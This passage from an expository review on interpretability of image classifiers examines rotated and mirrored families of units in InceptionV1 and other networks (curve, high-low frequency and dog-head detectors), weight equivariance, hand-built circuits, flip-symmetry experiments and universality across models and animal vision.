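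A line looks the same after a half-turn, so a family of line detectors repeats after 180 degrees. A family of edge detectors does so only if its units respond the same way whichever side of the edge is light. Complex Gabors roughly do this, but a single conv2d0 filter that responds only when the light side is on the left does not.

Hatch textures consist of two sets of parallel lines that cross at right angles. If the two sets match, a quarter-turn puts each where the other was, so a hatch family repeats after 90 degrees. If one set were darker or more closely packed, the texture would repeat only after a half-turn. A shorter period also means that the same number of units can cover the range at finer intervals. Ten evenly spaced members would be 36 degrees apart in a curve family, 18 in a line family and 9 in a hatch family.

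A direct test of whether a unit distinguishes polarity would rotate a pattern that changes under a half-turn, such as a step from black to white, through all 360 degrees. On a radial tuning plot, a unit that needs the light on one side would have one lobe, and a unit that responds to either polarity would have two equal lobes pointing in opposite directions. The early curve units fall between these cases because they also respond faintly 180 degrees from their preferred orientation.

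The closest published measurement is Gorton's comparison of line and curve features using a group crosscoder. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Gorton's version takes mixed3b's response to an untransformed image and predicts the layer's responses to all 32 rotated and reflected versions. Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version, and two blocks are similar when the layer represents the feature the same way after both transformations. For the line feature, blocks half a turn apart matched. Gorton shows this comparison for only three features, chosen for their decreasing curvature, so it doesn't cover hatches. The features are also directions across many mixed3b units rather than individual line units in conv2d2.

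The grouping of individual edge, line and hatch units is based mainly on inspection. Researchers sorted InceptionV1's first 1,056 units by looking at generated images, photographs that excited each unit, and its incoming and outgoing weights. They studied some units at length but spent only a few minutes on many others, and they regarded some of their families as probably real and others as convenient groupings. Olah and colleagues recommend the test with rotated photographs for such families, but the results they cite are for curves.

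Inspection can be misleading, especially for textures. One VGG-19 unit that Cadena and colleagues examined responds to a dark grid on a lighter background at any angle. Someone who saw only one picture of its preferred stimulus could mistake the unit for a hatch detector with a preferred orientation, but its orientation tuning curve would be flat.

Sorting whole units into families can also leave members out. Unit 44 of conv2d1 did not fit any of the original categories. Using ordinary sparse autoencoders, Gorton found that it contributes to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A count of complex Gabor units would miss its contribution to the complex Gabor features.

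### Orientation measured in other trained networks

Several later studies measured orientation tuning with methods from neuroscience, usually by showing a network gratings (regular patterns of parallel stripes). An early example, *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018), describes averaging each channel's response over the image as the grating turns. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) combines each first-layer unit's responses to gratings at eight angles into one vector. This vector gives the unit's preferred orientation and the strength of that preference, but it discards the shape of the tuning curve, which is needed to test whether units are copies of one another.

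Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, measured the shape of each unit's orientation tuning curve. They filtered photographs to keep only a narrow band of orientations, randomised the phases, and showed the results to VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. Each of their four image sets had 48 images at every whole degree from 0 to 179. They then fitted each unit's responses with a von Mises function, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, whose centre, width, height and baseline could vary.

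About 30% of the units fitted too poorly to analyse further. Among the rest, the preferred orientations of units in middle and deep layers clustered around vertical and horizontal, and the most narrowly tuned units generally preferred those angles too. So across these layers as a whole, the units do not share the same tuning shape and their preferred orientations are not evenly spaced. Some well-formed families could still exist within these layers, because Henderson and Serences did not sort the units by what they detect. They also counted each position in a feature map separately, so one filter could count as many units.

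For edge filters, Henderson and Serences's result depended on the stimulus. Tests with filtered photographs found no preference for vertical and horizontal in the first layer, but tests with fine gratings found many first-layer units that preferred those angles. Henderson and Serences suggest that early units, which have small receptive fields, respond poorly to the coarse patterns that dominate the photographs. A tuning experiment on InceptionV1's edge units would therefore need patterns at several scales.

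*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a whole layer's response changes when a Gabor pattern turns slightly. VGG16, ResNet18 and vision transformers were all most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, and untrained versions of the networks did not show this bias. Because the measurement covers a whole layer, it cannot be used to identify individual rotated copies of a unit.

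The most recent measurements also come from vision transformers, which can combine information from across the whole image in every layer instead of sliding small filters over it. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used gratings at 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases. Their selectivity index is

|Σ r(θ)·e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

where r(θ) is a unit's response at orientation θ after subtracting its smallest response. The index is 0 for a flat tuning curve and 1 for a unit that responds at a single orientation. They counted a unit as selective only if its index beat those from shuffled copies of its own data. For each shuffle they took the best of the five frequencies, just as they had for the real responses, which keeps that choice from inflating the count.

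Selective units were most common in early and middle layers. Their tuning curves generally fell to half their height between 15 and 40 degrees from the peak. At those widths, three to six evenly spaced copies would cover 180 degrees at half their maximum response or more. But the index takes an absolute value, which removes the preferred orientation, so a layer in which every unit preferred vertical could score as highly as one whose units covered all orientations.

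Neither Henderson and Serences nor Mohan and colleagues could test whether edge families repeat after 180 degrees, because a half-turn only shifts a grating's phase and both studies averaged over phase. In an experiment like this, a complex Gabor and a unit that responds only when the light side is on the left could have identical tuning curves.

### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

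*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues, studies fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Photographs that excite one of these units, unit 136, often show a sharply focused object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. A half-turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, so this family should repeat only after 360 degrees.

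Before drawing any test stimuli, the researchers generated a varied set of images that strongly excited unit 136, much as Cadena and colleagues did. All of the images contained the contrast between fine and coarse texture. This makes it less likely that the unit also responds to something unrelated, but doesn't rule it out.

For the tuning experiment, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other, then rotated them. They did not know which frequencies to use or how different the two halves had to be, so they also varied the ratio between the frequencies and measured every unit at each combination of orientation and ratio. With only one ratio, a unit that needed a larger difference might not have responded at any angle and would have seemed to be missing from the family. Varying both also shows whether a unit keeps its preferred orientation when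 the textures change.

Each unit clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen spanned the full 360 degrees. If evenly spaced, they would be 24 degrees apart. The researchers published the responses as plots, without fitted centres or widths, so readers have to judge by eye, as with the curve units, whether the spacing is even and the tuning shapes are the same.

The drawn textures could have introduced an artefact. In a related test with a single texture, the researchers built the pattern from cosine waves at right angles and noted that it was not exactly the same at every rotation. If the two-sided drawings used the same texture, a unit's response might depend partly on the direction of the waves. But a pattern made from two equal waves repeats after a quarter-turn, so this effect would produce four peaks in the response over a full rotation and could not by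 itself explain a unit with one preferred range of orientations.

The units' response to colour is less certain. They get their fine-texture signal from a group of earlier units that also seems to respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, and the generated images show those colours on the fine-textured side. A grid that varies only orientation and frequency ratio cannot measure this colour preference or show whether it is equal across the family.

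### Boundaries, and which side is fine

High-low units often respond at the edges of objects, but they are probably not just boundary detectors. In some photographs, unit 136 responds where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets the shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, although no object ends at either place.

More general detectors of object boundaries appear one layer later, in mixed3b, and use high-low units as one of several inputs. Unit 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries using input from edge, colour-contrast and line-end detectors as well as high-low units. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b units by the overall strength of their weights from the high-low family. Eight of the top 20 take part in some sort of boundary detection.

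These later units often respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture. High-low units that detect a change across a vertical line strongly excite unit 345, whether the fine side is on the left or the right. This makes sense for a boundary detector, since either the object or its background may be the blurred one. If a high-low unit that prefers orientation φ responds with t(θ − φ), adding an equal copy with the opposite polarity gives

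t(θ − φ) + t(θ − φ − 180°).

Replacing θ with θ + 180° swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Units from a family that repeats after 360 degrees can therefore be combined into units that repeat after 180 degrees, much as Gabor filters of opposite sign are combined into complex Gabors. The combined units need not be exact opposites. In a family of fifteen evenly spaced units, no two are exactly 180 degrees apart, but each unit would have two others within 12 degrees of its opposite.

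High-low units can also inhibit later units. A change in texture partway across an object may mean that the object has ended, so negative weights can help a unit detect shapes that should continue without a break. For mixed3b unit 314, a double boundary detector, the axis of the texture change affects the sign of the weight, but which side has the fine texture makes little difference.

The evidence for this indifference comes from weights. A direct test would swap the textures in a drawing and measure the boundary units' responses again. A unit that is indifferent to which side has the finer texture may still distinguish the two sides by another cue, and mixed3b unit 376 may do so by fur. Schubert and colleagues include it among their examples of boundary detectors, but Gorton reports that it responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton's sparse autoencoder appears to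 split the unit into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

### How the evidence compares

Researchers might expect to find curve detectors, because neuroscientists had already found curve-selective cells in animals, and it is easy to imagine how edges combine into a curve and why a network would need one. That expectation could lead them to read curves into ambiguous images. High-low frequency detectors came as a surprise, so prior expectation is a poor explanation for their discovery. Finding them also counters the more general worry that these methods work only for features people find intuitive.

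Although the discovery was a surprise, Schubert and colleagues' expectations could still have shaped the tuning experiment, because by then they had a label for the units and drew stimuli to match it, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. The experiment could still have failed if the units had responded at every orientation, or if their preferences had clustered in a few directions.

| Published evidence in InceptionV1 | Edge, line and hatch units | High-low frequency units | Curve units in mixed3b |
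|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves from drawn stimuli | none for the families | orientation by frequency ratio | orientation by curvature |
| Response of the family to rotated photographs | none | none | all ten units |
| Hand-labelled photographs across the response range | none | none | one unit |

The curve family has the strongest support as a set of rotated copies. The high-low family comes next, with a good test of coverage but no test using rotated photographs and no study of its weak responses. Edge and line units are more familiar, but there is less direct evidence that they form families of copies. This gap matters least in conv2d0, where anyone can compare the filters directly, and more for the lines and hatches of conv2d2, whose preferred patterns depend on two earlier layers. Rotating a black-and-white edge, a line and a hatch through 360 degrees, at several scales, would test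 those families and their periods in one experiment.

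## Rotated and mirrored patterns in the weights

Tuning curves show how units respond to the images an experimenter chose. The weights determine how units respond to every image, so they can be used to check for families without depending on the choice of stimuli. If the curve unit at 90 degrees is a rotated copy of the unit at 0 degrees, the connections that build it should generally be rotated copies too. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in several of InceptionV1's families, including mirror-image pairs of units.

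### The weight equation

They write the condition as

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Here a is a unit at one position, b is a unit in the next layer at another position, and W(a→b) is the weight that connects them. T is a transformation, such as a quarter-turn about the centre of the image, that maps each unit to its rotated copy at the rotated position. Under the equation, a weight can depend on the position and orientation of the two units relative to each other, but not on the orientation of the pair as a whole. Convolution enforces the same rule for shifts, but InceptionV1's design does not enforce it for rotations.

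It is easy to see why such weights produce copies. Write r_a(x) for the response of unit a to the image x, and suppose the lower units already exchange their responses when the image turns, so that T(a) responds to the turned image exactly as a responded to the original. The total that reaches T(b) from the turned image is then

Σ_a W(T(a)→T(b))·r_T(a)(Tx) = Σ_a W(a→b)·r_a(x),

which is the total that reached b from the original. If b and T(b) also have the same bias, a constant that each unit adds before its ReLU, their responses match. The argument starts from the pixels, which turn with the image by definition, and repeats at each layer.

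The converse does not always hold, because units can behave as copies even when their weights differ. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so one copy can respond twice as strongly as the others if every later weight applied to it is half as large. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that when every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, a transformation can only permute the units and rescale them by positive factors. Weights can also differ when lower units are redundant. If two lower units always respond alike, b can take all its input from one and T(b) from the other, and the totals will still agree. A whole network can even give the same answer for every picture and its mirror image without containing mirrored units. In one of Bökman and Kahl's examples, an important feature appears in several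 orientations in every picture, so the network only needs to detect it in one orientation.

A mismatch between weights is only weak evidence against a family, but a full match would be conclusive evidence for one. In practice, researchers compare only the largest weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say in *Visualizing Weights* that they don't know how much the long tail of small weights matters.

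### Two ingredients in a rotating layout

A high-low frequency detector could get its orientation in at least two ways. It could combine texture detectors that have no orientation, placed on opposite sides of a boundary, or it could inherit its orientation from earlier units that already detect a change of texture at that angle. We can tell these apart from the weights but not from tuning curves, because both would give a unit with one preferred orientation.

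*High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with unit 110 of mixed3a. Most of the conv2d2 units that feed it either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other detectors have the same arrangement at other angles. The researchers were surprised that the same two groups of conv2d2 units feed every detector in the family. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

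To check that the groups were real, they used one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of numbers by a sum of a few components, each the product of two lists that contain no negative numbers. The one-sided version drops that restriction for one of the lists. For a detector d, a position p and a conv2d2 unit c, the approximation is

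W_d(p, c) ≈ S_d,high(p)·C_high(c) + S_d,low(p)·C_low(c).

The lists C_high and C_low give the make-up of the two groups. All the detectors share these lists, which have no negative entries. The grids S give the spatial layout for each detector. Their entries can be positive or negative, because the same fine-texture units have to excite a detector on one side and inhibit it on the other. Any difference between detectors, including orientation, has to be in S. The five largest entries run from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency group and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency group, so neither group depends on a single unit. Schubert and colleagues also found two such groups one layer earlier, in conv2d1, after removing the non-linear steps in between.

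Images generated to excite each group show generic fine texture for one and coarse texture for the other. A group that responded to only one particular fine texture might produce a similar image, so the researchers tested the groups separately from the detectors, using drawings with a single texture throughout. They rotated the texture and varied its wavelength from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. Rotation had little effect on either group. Averaged over angles, the high-frequency group responded to short wavelengths and the low-frequency group to long ones. The groups therefore have little orientation of their own, and the detectors must get theirs from how the groups are laid out.

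In that layout, the two grids are close to exact opposites: wherever high-frequency units excite a detector, low-frequency units inhibit it. The weights in each column roughly follow the pattern 1-2-1, which reminded the researchers of the Sobel filter, a classic tool for finding edges. An idealised version of the high-frequency grid, for a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, would be:

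| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The low-frequency grid has the same numbers with the signs reversed. Suppose each group outputs 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere. An image with fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right then gives 4 + 4 = 8. Fine texture everywhere gives 4 − 4 = 0, and so does coarse texture everywhere. Swapping the two sides gives −8, which the ReLU sets to zero. The detector therefore responds only when the texture changes in one particular direction. Turning the grid by 90 degrees gives a detector for fine texture above or below. A weighted mixture of the upright and turned grids covers the angles in between, so even a 3×3 grid can represent fifteen orientations.

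InceptionV1's own design may have made the two groups look cleaner than they would otherwise. Between conv2d2 and the 3×3 filters of mixed3a there is a bottleneck, a step that first mixes the conv2d2 units into a smaller number of intermediate channels. The researchers analysed the product of the two sets of weights. If B_m(c) is the weight from unit c to channel m, and K_d,m(p) is the weight from channel m to detector d, that product is

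Σ_m K_d,m(p)·B_m(c),

which already has the form of the factorisation, with one component per channel. A small number of components is therefore partly built in. The bottleneck doesn't explain why two components account for so much, why one is for fine texture and the other for coarse, or why the layout turns from one detector to the next. Schubert and colleagues also recovered similar groups from networks that have no such bottleneck, which makes it an unlikely explanation for the main result. Their published layouts cover six of the fifteen detectors, and at least one input, conv2d2 unit 181, fits the two-group description less neatly.

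Multiplying weights together like this ignores the ReLU between them, which can hide a real connection in other circuits. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary unit 345 in mixed3b, which takes input from high-low units of both polarities. If one of these units has a total input of z and its opposite has −z, their outputs add up to |z| with the ReLUs but cancel to 0 without them. The multiplied weights then show no influence from the fine-texture units two layers back, although those units strongly affect the boundary unit in both directions.

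InceptionV1 also combines oriented units into units with no orientation, using the rotating layout in reverse. For example, several units that detect green on one side and purple on the other, at different angles, feed a unit that detects green in the centre with purple around it. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the high-low circuit's weight pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. Curve units combine into circle detectors in the same way. Small curve units feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large curve units feed a large one in mixed4a.

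### From early curves to later ones

The connections from the curve units of mixed3a to those of mixed3b are a harder test of the weight equation, because the units at both ends have an orientation. Each connection is a 5×5 grid of weights. If the equation holds, the grid linking a mixed3a unit at angle α to a mixed3b unit at angle β should be a pattern that depends only on β − α, rotated by α. Four units in each layer, spaced a quarter-turn apart, have sixteen grids between them. The equation predicts four distinct grids, each appearing in four rotations.

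Olah and colleagues display such a set. When the early and later units have the same orientation, the weights are strongly positive along an arc shaped like the curve the later unit detects, with small negative or zero weights around it. *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues first described this circuit, interprets the arc as a search for tangent curves. At each point along its own curve, the later unit is excited by an early unit that detects a short piece of curve in nearly the same direction. When the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, and this inhibition should cancel the early units' echoes. Across later units, the arc rotates with the preferred orientation.

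When the early and later units differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the early unit is better aligned with the curve. The direction of an arc changes along its length, so an early unit that is turned a little matches a stretch further along. An early unit turned the other way should have stronger positive weights at the other end.

The published example is favourable. Olah and colleagues state that they chose these units to make the circuit as simple as possible to explain, and that the units have clean weights and even spacing. The mixed3b family has ten members, and the other six may be messier. Quarter-turns also make the comparison easier, because they map a square grid exactly onto itself, while turns of 36 degrees don't. The researchers compare the grids by eye and give no figure for how closely they match. The example shows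 that InceptionV1 contains a nearly symmetric circuit, but not how symmetric the whole curve family is.

### A curve circuit written by hand

If the trained weights follow a rule this simple, a person should be able to write down weights that do the same job. Chris Olah did this, and Nick Cammarata developed the result further for *Curve Circuits*. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set the weights without looking at the original network's weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

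The program has few stages. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and these two together feed the final curve detectors. At every stage, the program gives positive weight along the tangent of the shape it is building, and each kind of shape comes in rotated copies. Shah estimates that the copying reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

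The hand-written units responded to drawn curves much like the trained ones, though the comparison was made with plots rather than a score. The hand-written units handled variation in colour and texture less well than the trained units.

The similarity in tuning is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the shape of a curve unit's heatmap follows from the geometry of arcs, so almost any working curve detector with some tolerance for orientation would produce a similar one. The fact that the program worked at all is more impressive, because errors in an early layer would have spread through the later ones. The program builds the copies in each family by rule, and these copies are enough to reproduce the main responses to drawn curves, so any irregularities in the trained weights aren't needed to reproduce them. Those irregularities could still matter for colour and texture, which the hand-written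 rule leaves out.

### Mirror images

The weight equation also applies when T is a left-right reflection. Mirroring a unit requires both flipping its grids of weights and swapping which lower units it reads from. For example, the upper half of an S bulges to the left and the lower half to the right, so an S-curve detector should read from left-bulging curve units at the top of its grid and from right-bulging ones at the bottom. A detector for a backwards S needs the opposite arrangement. InceptionV1's S-curve detectors do come in flipped pairs, but the mirrored circuits whose weights Olah and colleagues display involve people and dogs.

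One pair of units responds to a person beside an animal. In the first unit, human detectors excite the side where the person should be and inhibit the other side, while dog detectors and a few others do the opposite. The second unit has the same weights with left and right exchanged. The layout is the same as in the high-low family, with a person and a dog in place of fine and coarse texture, but this family has two members instead of fifteen.

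InceptionV1 detects dog heads with a longer circuit that spans four layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. These two pathways stay separate for three layers, and each inhibits the other at every step. A later unit combines them and responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and find it surprising that training produced it, since a unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been simpler.

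Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. In an idealised circuit with full mutual inhibition, the left pathway outputs l − r when that is positive, the right pathway outputs r − l when that is positive, and the final unit adds them to get |l − r|. Mirroring the image swaps l and r, which leaves this sum unchanged. The final unit responds strongly to strong evidence for one direction alone but not to equal evidence for both, so Olah and colleagues say the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive or. The real circuit is less strict because some parts of a head also influence the later units by more direct routes.

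Units for a head with a neck take input from head detectors only on the side where the head belongs. In the final step, the region that excites the combined unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point.

The evidence above comes from reading weights, but Olah also reports an intervention. When the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence that the network uses the right-facing unit and that its mirrored counterpart can't fully replace it. But the slides don't give error rates or report what happened to animals facing left, which would be a useful comparison.

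Bökman and Kahl tested mirror symmetry across all the filters of a network at once. They write the weight equation for reflections as

τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀,

where ψ contains all the weights of a layer and τ flips each grid from left to right. P₀ relabels the units below and P₁ the units in the layer itself. In words, flipping every filter should have the same effect as renaming the units. A unit that keeps its own name under P₁ is mirror-symmetric, at least up to a renaming of its inputs, and two units that exchange names are twins. The researchers trained versions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and searched for the best relabelling. In a network that they had penalised for giving different outputs for an image and its mirror image, each of the 64 first-layer filters was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. Without the penalty,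 the twins were still there but resembled each other less.

### Why flips remain where rotations fade

Olah and colleagues observe that rotated copies become less prominent in InceptionV1's middle layers while horizontally flipped pairs become common, though they give no counts. Mirrored pairs also exist in earlier layers, because a full family of curve detectors contains the mirror image of each member. Between the layers that detect arcs and those that detect heads, the network loses most of the rotated copies but keeps the mirrored ones.

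The obvious explanation is that photographs are upright. A small piece of contour can lie at any angle, as the arcs around a cup's rim do, but dogs seldom appear upside down or on their sides, though they face both left and right. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, argue that nothing in a convolutional network's architecture favours left-right reflections over vertical reflections or quarter-turns, so any preference must come from training. They note that many natural objects stand upright and have matching left and right halves, so mirroring a photograph left to right gives an equally natural one, while turning it on its side does not.

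Their experiments support part of this. They showed AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, computer-generated objects from nine angles, ranging from one profile to the other, and measured how far each layer distinguished between views while treating mirrored views alike. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, this measure stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first layer after them. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump. Replacing that layer with a plain average over positions gave almost the same result, which suggests that the last convolutional layer already responds to a mirrored image with mirrored feature maps.

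This is not quite evidence for flipped pairs, because Farzmahdi and colleagues define equivariance as flipping each feature map in place, with no exchange between units. A pair of units that detect left-facing and right-facing dogs would fail that definition, and averaging each unit's map over positions would leave two numbers that swap when the image flips. Their result fits the units that combine both pathways better than it fits the pathways themselves.

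Another explanation is that researchers routinely flip training images at random, which teaches a network to treat both versions alike, but rarely rotate them by large angles. Bökman and Kahl trained networks with and without such flips, so the effect of the flips can be measured. To measure symmetry, they flipped all of a network's filters, relabelled the units to match the original as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. If every unit is symmetric or has an exact mirror image among the other units, the averaging changes nothing. Otherwise the averaged network loses accuracy, and the share it loses is called the "barrier".

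| Training of VGG11 on CIFAR10 | Accuracy | Relative change in output when the image is flipped | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| without random flips | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| with random flips | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| with random flips and a penalty for asymmetry | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |

Training with random flips reduces the barrier only slightly. Networks that never saw an artificially flipped image were almost as close to their own mirror images, presumably because the photographs already show cars and horses facing both ways. Flip augmentation therefore looks like a contributing cause at most. However, these are small networks trained on tiny images, and the barrier is measured over the whole network, not the middle layers specifically.

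Bökman and Kahl also give a theoretical reason to expect mirrored units. If a second network starts with every filter flipped and sees every training image flipped, it will end up as an exact mirror image of the first. When flipped images are as likely as the originals, this second training run is just as likely as the first. Entezari and colleagues have conjectured that networks trained on the same data mostly end up alike, apart from the order of their units. If so, reordering the first network's units should nearly turn it into its mirror image, so each unit must be roughly symmetric or have a mirrored twin. The same reasoning applies to vertical flips and quarter-turns wherever the training images are equally likely in every orientation. Ordinary photographs don't meet that condition, but a network trained on photographs turned by random quarter-turns should keep rotated copies of its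 dog-head detectors. Bökman and Kahl tested only left-right flips.

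## The same families in other networks and in animal vision

Most of the evidence so far comes from one trained network, InceptionV1. Its families could be a product of its design, or of chance in a single training run. If they instead reflect something about photographs and the task of recognising what is in them, other networks trained on photographs should form similar ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculate more generally that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form across different models and tasks. They call this idea universality.

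### Curve and high-low units in other classifiers

Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They show curve and high-low frequency units from InceptionV1 beside those from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a network of about 50 layers arranged in blocks that each add their output to their input. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in networks trained on Places365, a set of photographs labelled by scene type instead of by object.

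*High-Low Frequency Detectors* adds InceptionV4 and gives the relative depth of the units, which is their layer number divided by the total number of layers. A dash in the table means only that neither publication reports the item.

| Network | Curve units | High-low units | Relative depth of high-low units | Fine and coarse input groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | found | found | 33% | found |
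| AlexNet | found | found | 29% | found |
| VGG19 | found | found | – | – |
| ResNetV2-50 | found | found | 29% | found |
| InceptionV3 | – | found | – | found |
| InceptionV4 | – | found | 33% | – |
| AlexNet trained on Places | – | three candidates | – | – |

The depths agree closely, but this is a coarse measure. AlexNet has so few layers that moving by one changes the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. Networks can also do very different amounts of computation before reaching the same relative depth. AlexNet's high-low units are in its second convolutional layer and read directly from the first, while the point 29% of the way through ResNetV2-50 is a dozen or more layers in.

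Schubert and colleagues also factorised the input weights of the high-low units in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. As in InceptionV1, they found one group of inputs for fine texture and one for coarse, with nearly opposite spatial layouts. In AlexNet these inputs are filters that act on pixels, whereas in InceptionV1 they are units from the third layer. The networks seem to reach the same arrangement from different parts, which is harder to dismiss than a resemblance between two pictures.

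Schubert and colleagues also state that each network has its own family covering all 360 degrees, with slightly different preferred angles. These differences are compatible with universality, since rotating every member of an evenly spaced family by the same amount leaves its coverage unchanged. But the published evidence for coverage in these other networks is a set of generated images, each shown next to the most similar unit in InceptionV1, and choosing units this way will tend to make the match look good. Testing the other networks with the drawn textures used on InceptionV1's family would be fairer, because it would also reveal missing angles and unequal tuning.

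The result for different training data is weaker. In AlexNet trained on Places, the researchers found one candidate with a left-right change of texture and two with vertical changes of opposite polarity. They expect most practical datasets to produce such units, though they concede that someone could construct an artificial dataset that doesn't. Blurred backgrounds are an obvious source of the contrast between fine and coarse texture, so training a network on photographs that are sharp throughout would be a useful test.

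Olah and colleagues call their cross-network evidence "anecdotal" and say that they had not put enough work into comparing models. Earlier researchers had found units in different networks whose responses were highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues explain that two units can be correlated and still detect different things. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, 110 show fur and 90 show both, a perfect dog detector and a perfect fur detector would have a correlation of 0.84. Olah and colleagues would prefer to characterise several features in detail, show that those exact features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them over several layers.

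A study could do much of the first part with tuning curves. Two units whose responses merely correlate on photographs are unlikely to agree on a whole grid of drawn arcs, at every orientation and curvature. A good study would decide in advance what counts as a match, apply that rule to several training runs of each design, and report the networks that failed. Mohan and colleagues' orientation measurements in vision transformers do not settle this question because they leave out preferred angles.

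How far universality holds affects how useful a detailed study of one network is. Olah and colleagues suggest that if it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few socially important models one at a time and hope that developers don't replace them every year.

### A network with rotation built in

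Researchers have often built copies into a network after seeing that training produced them. A network without convolution learns the same Gabor filter at many positions, and convolution makes those shifted copies automatic. Convolutional networks still learn rotated copies in their first layer, and a 2011 model built those in too by shifting, rotating and scaling a single Gabor filter. Olah and colleagues instead used a network with designed copies to check their account of the copies that form without design.

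The researchers trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Half its units came in sets of 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, and the other half were rotation-invariant. For the rotated units, the weight equation from the previous section holds by construction, at least as closely as a square grid allows. Training adjusts one template per set, and the architecture supplies the other 15 versions. They did not try to tune the model, and they describe its test accuracy as "abysmal".

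In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they nevertheless found counterparts to many of InceptionV1's large rotated families. These included curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (which respond to a sharp curve sticking out), and detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction.

Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. They had worried that people who spend years looking at pictures of units may fool themselves. If the ten members of the curve family were really different detectors that happened to look alike, no single template could replace them, and there would be little reason to expect a network restricted to templates and their rotations to learn one for curves. The architecture required copies of something, but it did not specify curves, divots or fur. The researchers named those patterns in advance, when the network could have learned others.

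The experiment cannot show that training tends to produce rotated copies, because this network's design imposed them. Nor can it show whether natural families are complete or evenly spaced. It provides evidence only about the content of the templates, and the researchers judged those matches by eye, without a score. They report "many" matches but not how many InceptionV1 families had no counterpart, or how many of the new templates resembled nothing in InceptionV1. Someone who knows curve detectors well is likely to find one in a large set of templates. A stronger check would have been to measure the new curve units on the same drawn arcs as the old ones, or to ask people who had never seen InceptionV1's units to sort the templates.

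The network's poor accuracy suggests that these families do not require a well-tuned classifier, but it also means that finding them here is no evidence that they help a network classify well. Lack of tuning may not be the only cause of the poor accuracy. With 16 rotations, the network stores each line pattern twice and each hatch pattern four times, and most of the rotated copies of a dog's head would be useless. Imposing the same 16 rotations at every depth therefore wastes units in a way that natural families do not. Olah and colleagues suggest that designers could use the copies that form naturally to choose which symmetries to build into which layers.

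### Curve cells and two-part cells in the cortex

All these networks are trained by the same method, and most on the same dataset. Finding the same feature in animal brains would be more striking, because brains share neither the method nor the dataset. Before anyone studied InceptionV1, Pasupathy and Connor had measured V4 cells that are a good parallel to individual curve units. To form a family, such cells would also need to cover all orientations and have matching tuning.

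Curve cells were found in animals before curve detectors were found in artificial networks, so they couldn't serve as a prediction. High-low frequency detectors were a better candidate. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that some neuroscientists had told them these detectors might turn up in biology. They wrote that discovering a feature in an artificial network and then finding it in an animal would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

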